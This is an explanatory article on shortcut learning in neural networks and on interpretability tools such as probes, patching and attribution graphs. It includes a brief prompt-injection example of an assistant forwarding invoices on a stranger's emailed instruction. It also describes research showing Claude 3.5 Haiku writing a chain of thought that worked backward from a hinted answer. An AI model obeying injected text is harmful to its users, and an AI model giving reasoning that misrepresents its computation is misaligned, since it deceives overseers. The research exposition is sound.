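# Detecting and limiting unintended shortcuts inside neural networks

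## What an internal shortcut is and why training produces it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers choose a general design and a set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on those examples are good enough. Because developers do not write the steps that turn an input into an output, those steps can differ from the ones they had in mind. An internal shortcut is a route through the network's computation that produces an output without the step or evidence the developers meant that output to depend on.

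In an extreme case, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest radiology benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model scored higher than every frontier image-reading model in the comparison and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Its correct answers came from the wording of the questions and from regularities in how the benchmark was built.

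Psychologists know the pattern from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's small involuntary movements and nearly always failed when it could not see the questioner.

The small model could not process images, so it had no alternative to the shortcut. Models that do process images are a harder case. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six widely used image benchmarks without supplying the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and they confidently described the missing images in detail. Accuracy fell when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess, so the two prompts may have triggered different computations. *The Illusion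 of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reported an earlier test on 175 questions that clinicians had picked because answering them required the image. Without the images, models still scored well above the 20% expected from chance, except GPT-4o, which mostly refused to answer and scored 3.4%.

None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one. It may be able to answer from the wording and still use the image. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 medical image questions with fewer such cues, on which accuracy from the text alone fell to 5.21%. The paper uses "route" to mean only an observable input path that can support an answer. A claim about an internal shortcut also needs evidence from the computation itself, gathered with tools such as probes, which read a network's activations, and patching, which replaces them.

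### How a network computes

A network is a sequence of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for an input are its activations, and a neuron is a unit that computes one of them.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own result to them:

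$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors that reach layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ for that layer's output. The running sum $h$ is a shared stream that every layer writes to and every later layer can read. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with a key from every position it can attend to. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted average of those positions' values to the stream. The other main operation, the feed-forward step, works on each position separately.

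Whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The last layers can therefore take a shortcut by reading a raw cue directly, even if the developers expected an intermediate conclusion to replace it. Standard attention also draws on any position it can reach, whether the text there came from the developer or from a stranger's web page.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Networks appear to store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is the leading explanation, though not a settled one, for why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Features stored this way overlap. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional layer if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but each active feature then also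 produces a reading of minus one half on the other two. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to undo the overlap by rewriting activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

A chain of thought, the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer, is one kind of intermediate result that people can read without any such tool. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can carry the reasoning that leads to the answer. But the question is also still in the input, and the model can compute an answer directly from it. The invented X-ray descriptions in *Mirage* are a warning that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, since the answers were often right even though the visual evidence described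 did not exist.

### Three kinds of shortcut

The most familiar kind of shortcut is reliance on an accidental cue. For example, an image classifier labels cows correctly on grass but fails when they are on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in the training photographs. The cue is real information about the training data, but it has no dependable connection with what the developers wanted the network to recognise.

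A bypass concerns an intermediate step. Suppose a diagnostic system must first fill in a form of findings ("fluid around the lung: yes") and then give a diagnosis based on the form. The form is the intended mediator, the internal step or readable intermediate result through which the developers want an influence to pass. Write the diagnosis as $f(x, m)$, where $x$ is the X-ray and $m$ the completed form. If

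$$f(x, m) \neq f(x', m)$$

for two X-rays $x$ and $x'$ with the same form, the image reaches the diagnosis by some path outside the form. The diagnosis may even be more accurate for it. But a doctor who has checked every entry on the form has not checked what the diagnosis rests on.

A model crosses a trust boundary when it lets information from one source affect something that source has no authority over. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her email, one message contains the sentence "forward all invoices to this address", and the assistant forwards them. The sentence came from a stranger, so the assistant should have used it only to write the summary and not followed it as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this behaviour are called prompt injection. A trust boundary can also separate different users' data, so that one customer's records must not affect another customer's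 answers.

These kinds overlap. The text-only X-ray model used accidental cues in the wording, and it also bypassed the step of reading the image, which the benchmark's developers meant the answer to depend on. The distinction matters for choosing a repair, because more varied photographs may fix the cow classifier, but more varied X-rays would not force a diagnosis to go through the form.

### Why training allows them

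Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The loss usually depends only on the output and the correct label, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Many different computations can produce a low loss, and the one that training finds depends on the network's initial weights, its design, and the size and regularity of the signals in the data.

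A classifier with two weights is enough to show this. Let the correct label $y$ be 1 or −1. The classifier receives an intended feature $x_1 = y$ and an accidental feature $x_2 = 3y$, computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and answers with the sign of the score. Both features predict the label perfectly; the accidental one is merely three times as large. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

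$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{ys}}\, y\,(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{ys}}\,(1, 3),$$

because $y^2 = 1$. The fraction in front shrinks as training goes on, but it is the same for both weights. Starting from zero, the weights therefore stay in the proportion 1 to 3. Call them $c$ and $3c$. The score is then

$$s = c\,y + 3c \cdot 3y = 10\,c\,y,$$

and the accidental feature supplies nine tenths of it. Now reverse the accidental feature at test time, so that $x_2 = -3y$. The score becomes $cy - 9cy = -8cy$, and every answer is wrong.

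The weights $(10c, 0)$ would have given the same scores on every training example, and so the same loss, and the reversal would not have affected them. Gradient descent reaches $(c, 3c)$ instead because it is the smallest departure from zero that yields those scores, with a length of about $3.2c$ against $10c$. More generally, an accidental feature $k$ times the size of the intended one contributes $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the score, so scale alone can determine which feature the model mainly relies on.

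Exceptions in the training data help, but slowly. If the accidental feature points the wrong way in 10% of the training examples, the first step is proportional to $0.9\,(1,3) + 0.1\,(1,-3) = (1,\,2.4)$, and a classifier with those weights gets every exception wrong. As its scores on the ordinary examples grow, those examples change the weights less, and the exceptions begin to dominate the updates. With small steps and long training, $w_1$ keeps growing while $w_2$ settles near $(\ln 9)/6$, about 0.37, and never returns to zero. The classifier gets the exceptions right once $w_1$ exceeds three times $w_2$. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that the same mechanism operates in larger networks, where the remaining signal comes mostly from examples that contradict the shortcut once the shortcut saturates. The paper also reports the finding of Hermann and colleagues (2024) that a network's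 choice of feature depends on predictivity (how reliably the feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it). Before the exceptions were added, the two features in the example were equally predictive, so the classifier's preference came entirely from availability.

Medical imaging has a close counterpart to the reversal. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* concerns scanners that image tissue with light and sound. Each device leaves a recognisable trace in its images. When the training data linked device and health status (a correlation of −0.5), a disease classifier did well if the test data preserved or strengthened that link, but its performance dropped sharply otherwise. A classifier trained without the correlation was stable throughout.

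### The general account, and its dependence on intention

Separate fields had described such failures for years under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) united them in the account that later work builds on. It arranges decision rules in nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, and only some of those keep working when the source changes. The paper calls a rule a shortcut if it works on new examples from the same source but fails when the source changes.

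Their toy experiment illustrates this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network classified new images with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify by location. It could equally have learned to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and testing on images from the original source could not have distinguished these rules. The choice of architecture can also rule out a shortcut that the data allow. According to a footnote, a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

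Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals. It learned to identify the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The shortcut became apparent when the detector performed poorly on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. With the usual classification loss, for example, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data of the same kind rarely removes the opportunity for a shortcut.

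*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) makes the claim about data more exact by treating learning as compression. The learner favours the rule with the shortest total length, which is the length of the rule plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. In an invented example, a crude rule takes 100 bits and leaves half a bit unexplained per example, while a refined rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The refined rule gives the shorter total only above 2,250 examples. More data can therefore move a learner off a trivial shortcut, but it can also move the learner towards a complicated, unreliable cue that a smaller dataset would not have justified, so in some regimes less data is safer. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved through features in the order the theory predicts.

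Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If the pneumonia detector's task is to estimate the risk for the next patient at a known hospital, the local rate of pneumonia is legitimate evidence that any competent doctor would use, but if the task is to read the lung, the same computation is a shortcut. An efficient internal route is therefore not a fault in itself. When a language model directly recalls a fact that a person would work out in two steps, the omission is a problem only if somebody was relying on the missing step to check the result.

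Shortcuts are also hard to define formally. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) define a core feature as one that matches the true label exactly. Another feature is a shortcut relative to it if, where the two conflict, the model wrongly relies more on that other feature. They prove that any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut, by constructing the shortcut feature from the model's own outputs. Under this definition every mistake counts as a shortcut, which is too broad to tell a developer what to repair.

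### Whether shortcuts have neurons of their own

The same paper's more influential idea is its assumption that a network's neurons divide into two disjoint groups, core neurons and shortcut neurons, each forming a sub-network that recognises its own feature. Li and colleagues model training as a game in which each training example is a player that can push the parameters towards either sub-network, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread in the next round, with a small chance of random switching. The core strategy has the highest payoff when the examples adopt it together, but the shortcut strategy can be safer when they are split between the two. If every update averages over the whole dataset, all the examples end up on the shortcut strategy. Normal training instead divides the examples at random into small batches, some of which happen to contain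 mostly core players. The core strategy gets its higher payoff in those batches and wins the game.

The experiments behind this are small. The main one uses coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Training on the whole dataset at once gave 97.10% test accuracy, and small batches gave 98.06%. This comparison is a weak measure of shortcut use because the test images came from the same source as the training images, so colour still predicts the label. Colour alone would have scored about 90%, so both networks must have learned a good deal about the digits.

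To check the assumption of separate neurons, the researchers froze a trained network and fitted two new output layers, one for digit and one for colour, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit layer used three and the colour layer used a different one. Digit and colour can therefore be read from a few separate neurons, but the penalty itself favours such a result. The test also does not show whether the other 28 neurons carry the same information or whether the layers below are divided at all.

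The assumption of disjoint groups is attractive because it splits the mathematics into two parts that hardly interact. It also makes repair look simple, since deleting the shortcut neurons would leave the core route intact. Li and colleagues have to assume that the connections between the groups contribute a vanishing share in the long run, and they concede in their discussion that the sub-networks interfere with each other in ways they have not analysed in detail. Superposition gives a general reason to expect such interference. In the layer with three features 120 degrees apart, deleting the direction of the first leaves the other two on a single line, pointing opposite ways, so that they cancel when both are active.

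Learning the accidental feature can also keep a network from learning the intended one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. This is the intended feature. The accidental feature is a third input that agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The analysis covers ordinary training in batches and doesn't assume that separate neurons learn the two features. The accidental feature grows exponentially fast and soon produces large, confident scores on the majority of examples, where it agrees with the label. The loss on those examples then flattens, which leaves too little training signal for the intended feature to grow. If $\lambda$ is small enough, accuracy approaches 1 on the majority and 0 on the exceptions,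 at a point in training where the network would have learned the intended rule without the accidental feature.

That is in tension with the hopeful result about small batches. The two theorems do not contradict each other outright, since LaBonte and Muthukumar need large batches and a nearly perfect correlation, while Li and colleagues start from sub-networks that have already formed. But random batches clearly do not provide general protection. When the correlation is weaker, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule, keeps the accidental feature, and splits into disjoint sub-networks. If that holds, certain networks would separate late in training, and a developer would have to check for this case by case.

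Even when a shortcut can be cleanly separated from the rest of a network, deleting it does not produce the network that training without it would have. The two-weight classifier has a separate weight for each feature. When the accidental weight is set to zero, the answers are correct, but the score falls from $10cy$ to $cy$. Because the accidental feature was also lowering the loss during training, the intended weight stopped growing at a tenth of the size it would have needed to produce the original score alone.

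## Testing whether an answer took a suspected route

If during training a robot always got the instruction for task A in front of one background and the instruction for task B in front of another, it may have learned to act on the background and ignore the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests for this by asking for task A in front of B's background, and vice versa. If the robot attempts the task that goes with the background, it has used the shortcut. Its shortcut rate is the percentage of test episodes in which this happens.

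The test is a sensible place to start because it needs no access to activations. It can show that the background affects what the robot does, but not which computation is responsible or whether the influence bypassed an intermediate step that somebody meant to check.

### What a probe can establish

The simplest tool for looking inside a network is a probe, which is a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from one layer's activations. To train it, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the property is known, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, and fits the classifier to the stored activations without changing the network. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer contains the property in an easily readable form.

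A probe may find information in a layer that later layers ignore. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ records the hospital, and the final score is $2a$. A probe can identify the hospital perfectly, but changing $b$ has no effect on the score. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers and also caution that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it. The two output layers that Li and colleagues fitted to their coloured-digit network were probes, so they did not show whether the network's own answer depended on the neurons they read.

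A probe can also miss information that matters. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) cites experiments on image models that count objects, which show that information can be easy to decode from a late layer but have no effect there, and can affect the output before a linear probe can easily read it. So a probe's result is a reason to run an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output.

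### Ablation and patching

In ablation, researchers overwrite a component's activation and check whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common replacement values: zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its value on a different input. Zero is the crudest. If a component's activation is normally near 10, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the output may change for that reason alone. The average reduces this problem and removes only what varies between inputs. Using the value from a different input, which is called activation patching, is more informative because the researcher can choose the input.

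1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the respect under suspicion. Call one clean and the other corrupted.
2. Run the network on both, store the activations, and record a score. A common choice is the difference between the logits of two answers, where a logit is the raw number that the network gives an answer before turning it into a probability.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the clean run. Let all later layers compute as usual.
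4. Work out how much of the clean score has come back.

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score −2 and the patched score 2.5, recovery is $(2.5+2)/(4+2) = 4.5/6$, or 75%. Patching a component with no influence on the difference gives 0%. Recovery falls below 0% if the patch moves the score further from the clean score, and exceeds 100% if the patched score overshoots the clean score.

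Cirillo and colleagues tested a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies present at each moment. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced one feed-forward output with the corresponding output from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording. Patching the first block in this way raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the answer. Patching only the second block, or only the third, also changed it. They conclude that the early modules are causally responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction. But the sounds of rain and a vacuum cleaner differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show which acoustic property those modules passed on. Testing for a particular cue requires two inputs that differ only in that cue.

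Patching can also target features instead of whole components. Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two language models as they worked on school mathematics problems, with and without a chain of thought. They then copied a few features from the run with a chain of thought into the run without one. This made the correct answer significantly more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Both models are very small by current standards, and an answer that becomes more probable can still be far from the most probable one.

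Each component needs its own patched run, which becomes expensive in a large network. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate based on the gradient, the rate at which the score $M$ changes with the activation $a$:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\cdot(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to compute these numbers for every component. But the formula assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate measured at a single point, so it can be wrong when the score is not linear. Suppose the score is $-2 + 6\min(a, 1)$, with $a = 0$ in the corrupted run and $a = 2$ in the clean run. The scores are again −2 and 4, so the true effect is 6. The gradient at the corrupted point is 6, so the formula gives $6 \times 2 = 12$, twice the true effect. At the clean point the gradient is 0, so the formula gives no effect.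 It is therefore safer to use the estimate to shortlist components and then measure the effect of each one by actually patching it.

Ordinary patching also has a limit that matters for bypasses. Once a component's activation changes, everything downstream can respond, so the result mixes all the routes from that component to the output. Path patching isolates one of them. Because every layer adds its output to the shared stream $h$, the researcher can give a single later component the altered input

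$$h - u_s + u_s',$$

where $u_s$ is the earlier component's normal output and $u_s'$ its output on the other input. She holds the components in between at their original values, so that the change can only travel directly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They arrived at a circuit, a sub-network responsible for a particular behaviour, of 26 attention heads (the units that move information between positions).

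### The test for a bypass

To test the diagnostic system $f(x, m)$ for a bypass, keep the form $m$ fixed, swap the X-ray $x$, and see how far the diagnosis moves. It takes four runs to get the full picture. The scores here are invented:

| | Original form | Form from the second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | 4 | 2 |
| Second X-ray | 1 | −2 |

With the original form held fixed, the new X-ray lowers the score from 4 to 1. This drop of 3 is the bypass, half of the total drop of 6 when both the X-ray and the form change. Changing only the form lowers the score by 2. The two separate drops add up to 5, and the remaining 1 appears only when both change together, so it belongs to neither route alone. The size of the bypass therefore depends on which form is held fixed. With the second form, changing the X-ray lowers the score from 2 to −2, a bypass of 4, so "half the influence bypasses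 the form" is true only for the test that holds the original form fixed.

Holding the mediator fixed is easy when it is text on a form, but inside a network the researcher first has to find it. If she freezes only part of it, influence passing through the rest will look like a bypass. If she freezes a whole layer at every position, she also blocks the bypass, because the raw cue and the intermediate conclusion share the same stream.

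Some combinations, such as a healthy lung with a form that reports fluid, may also never have occurred in training, so the network's response may reflect the unfamiliar input more than its usual behavior. One remedy is to choose two X-rays that differ in the suspected cue but should produce the same form. A developer should look at the size of each change as well as the average, since the effects of a cue that raises some scores and lowers others can average out to zero.

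### Why shares need not add up

The missing 1 in the table is a mild case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the ways in which components combine into AND, OR and ADDER gates, and separates them by patching in both directions. One direction restores a clean activation in the corrupted run, and the other puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. For two equally important components A and B, the results are:

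| How A and B combine | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both | 0% recovered | 100% lost |
| OR: either is enough | 100% recovered | 0% lost |
| ADDER: their effects add | 50% recovered | 50% lost |

The figures for B are the same, so the two recoveries sum to 200% under OR and 0% under AND. The sound classifier behaved like an OR gate, since each of three early patches was enough on its own to change the answer. A developer who only corrupts components in the clean run would see no effect from corrupting either half of an OR gate alone, and might wrongly rule out a shortcut that the network is using.

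Language models contain backup routes to the same answer, some of which become active only after an ablation. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated three attention heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would have been the obvious explanation.

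If removing a component has no effect, the network may not use it, or other components may have compensated for its loss. This is a serious problem for using ablation to test what a network normally does. Researchers can partly address it with path patching, which holds later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate, leaving only the component's direct contribution to the output. They can also ablate suspected replacements along with the component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation is usually incomplete and varies considerably between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. A large drop after ablation is therefore still good evidence that the model uses a component, but there is no standard way to correct a small drop for compensation.

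### Joining the effects into a map

Testing routes one at a time works when there are only a few suspects. Attribution graphs attempt to show the routes behind one answer together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they developed at Anthropic, in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates the model's feed-forward steps using a few active features at a time. For a given prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as separate nodes so that the rebuilt computation matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations.

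With those parts frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. Here the shares do add up, but only because freezing has removed the interactions that would have spoiled the sum.

To measure influence over several steps, the researchers take the absolute values of these contributions and scale them so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. Multiplying along a path gives the strength of that path, and adding over all paths gives total influence. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled contributions, the total is

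$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I.$$

In a small invented graph, the answer "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from a "Texas" feature, 0.2 directly from "Dallas" and 0.2 from an error node. "Texas" gets 0.9 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.1 from error. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has strength $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and the direct path has 0.2, for a total of 0.74. The other 0.26 comes from errors that nobody can interpret. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a path that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

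The example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip the state. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step does affect the answer. The swap doesn't measure the direct route. The bypass test would do so by holding the Texas features fixed, changing the city, and measuring how much support for "Austin" disappears.

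#### A chain of thought that started from the answer

The same study contains the clearest example so far of a graph showing that a model's written reasoning misrepresented its computation. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had got 4 by hand. The model cannot work out this cosine directly, but its chain of thought gave the value as 0.8 and arrived at 4. (The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755.) In the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as a step towards that answer.

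The graph describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. They also tried a problem the model could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. There, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer, and the graph contained a real square-root step.

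This is strong evidence about these prompts, because the results from the graph, the intervention on the model and the changed hint are together hard to explain unless the model used the suggested answer to produce the written step. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also could not explain why the model used the hint, because that is determined by the attention weights, which the method freezes.

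#### How much of the computation a graph recovers

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured performance more exactly, mostly on a small 18-layer model. When they replaced the model's feed-forward steps with transcoder features and included no error nodes, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. In one representative graph, features or input tokens accounted for 80% of the important inputs to nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

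The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so readers normally see a pruned version. The default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

How well a graph predicts the effects of interventions matters more for detecting shortcuts. Across pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the earlier feature, which is good enough for choosing which routes to test. One layer after a change, the substitute and the real model respond in similar directions, but the discrepancies compound significantly over further layers.

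Freezing attention leaves a more basic gap. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model had recognised the right year. Lindsey and colleagues found a worse case with a prompt that disguised a dangerous request. The model began to comply, then stopped at the start of a new sentence. Setting the "new sentence" features to zero with attention frozen mostly made the model refuse directly, but the same intervention made it keep complying when attention was free to respond. A developer who relied on the frozen version would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what those features do.

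Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since collaborated on replications and extensions of the method, published by Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research. Wider use makes it easier to check particular graphs, but the graphs still don't fully account for attention.

### Cues that spread through an image classifier

Patching assumes that the researcher knows where to patch. In an image the obvious place is where the cue is, and Wang and Lu tested how long that remains true. They took an image $x$ and a matched copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$, and ran both through the same classifier. At each depth in turn, they overwrote the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy and let the network finish. If $z$ is the logit of the class originally predicted, the measure at layer $l$ is

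$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l^{\text{patched}}}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

$W_l$ uses the recovery formula, with the cue-free image as the destination. Suppose the logit is 6 with the cue and 2 without it. If a patch at an early layer lowers the logit to 2.4, $W_l$ is 0.9, so patching that location can still remove most of the cue's influence. If a patch at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, $W_l$ is 0.1. Wang and Lu define "lock-in" as the point at which $W_l$ falls to 0.2 or below for three successive tested layers.

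The experiments used two datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds links land and water birds to land and water backgrounds, and UrbanCars links types of car to both a background and an accompanying object. The classifiers were a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. Between 86.2% and 93.1% of the image–cue pairs reached lock-in, at a median depth of 57–66% of the way through the network. In 79.6–88.5% of pairs, the cue's trace had begun to spread to other locations before the local patch lost its effect.

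In Wang and Lu's experiments, a visual cue kept influencing image classifiers even after it was erased from its original location halfway through the computation, because the network had already copied it elsewhere. The paper's subtitle, in which classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", could be misread as meaning that removing the cue from the image has no effect. It does change the output, and Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which it lowered the logit by at least 0.5.

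The transformer's design itself also causes some loss of local control. The standard version of ViT-B/16 computes its answer from a special classification token that corresponds to no part of the image, and Wang and Lu never overwrite that token. By the last layer, patching the image positions cannot affect the answer. Their finding is therefore more about how early control disappears than whether it does. ResNet-50 normally averages over all positions at the end, so its results, 90.8% on Waterbirds and 86.2% on UrbanCars, are more informative.

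The point of lock-in also predicts where a correction works best, although it was not defined that way. Wang and Lu trained a module to rebuild the activations at the cue's location as they would be without the cue. The best layer for this correction came before lock-in in 83.4–91.0% of cases. Correcting before lock-in gave accuracy 6.1–8.6 percentage points higher on the worst-performing group of images than correcting at the best layer after it. Compared with the best single depth, varying the depth by image raised worst-group accuracy from 91.4% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 73.9% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The method requires a mask that marks the cue, so it applies only to shortcuts somebody has already found. The results also mean that a test that patches the cue's location at a late layer can show no effect even though the answer depends on the cue.

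Wang and Lu build on earlier layer-by-layer studies of shortcuts. In *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained convolutional networks on small images, some with an added patch that was linked to the label. The patch did more damage to deeper layers when it appeared on every image of a class rather than only some, and when it was tied to a single class. Tsoy and Konstantinov identify forgetting of shortcut-free features as a key reason accuracy dropped. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's theoretical result, in which an accidental feature uses up the training signal that the intended one needed. An activation-patching experiment would not easily detect this damage, because there is no activation to restore if the network never kept the feature.

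A later paper, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025), found the effects of shortcuts spread across the layers instead of concentrated in a few. Wang and Lu also found that lock-in depth varied considerably between images. Together, these results make it unlikely that developers can rely on checking a single layer.

### When a patch creates the effect it measures

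The errors discussed so far mostly involve missing a route that exists. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching can also appear to reveal a route that doesn't exist. Their argument was about subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction.

Two numbers are enough to reproduce the problem. Let an activation be $(a, b)$. The first number records the cue, 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $b$, which is 0 in both runs. Patching the whole activation turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, and the output stays the same, which is correct. Now patch only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The clean and corrupted activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patched activation is

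$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The patch sets $b$ to 1, a value $b$ takes in neither run, and the output changes. A search for the direction with the largest effect tends to find such diagonals. Makelov and colleagues found examples in the name-completion task and in factual recall.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but accepted that the examples had moved the field forward. The arithmetic of the diagonal isn't in doubt, but there is disagreement over how often it misleads anyone and whether a direction is suspect merely because part of it has no effect on later layers. Having such a part may be normal when a network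 spreads a property over many directions.

A developer can take precautions without settling that dispute. If patching a direction has a strong effect but patching the whole component has none, the effect needs another explanation. She can also remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and repeat the patch. In the example, that leaves only $b$, which is the same in both runs, so the patch has no effect.

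### When several explanations fit

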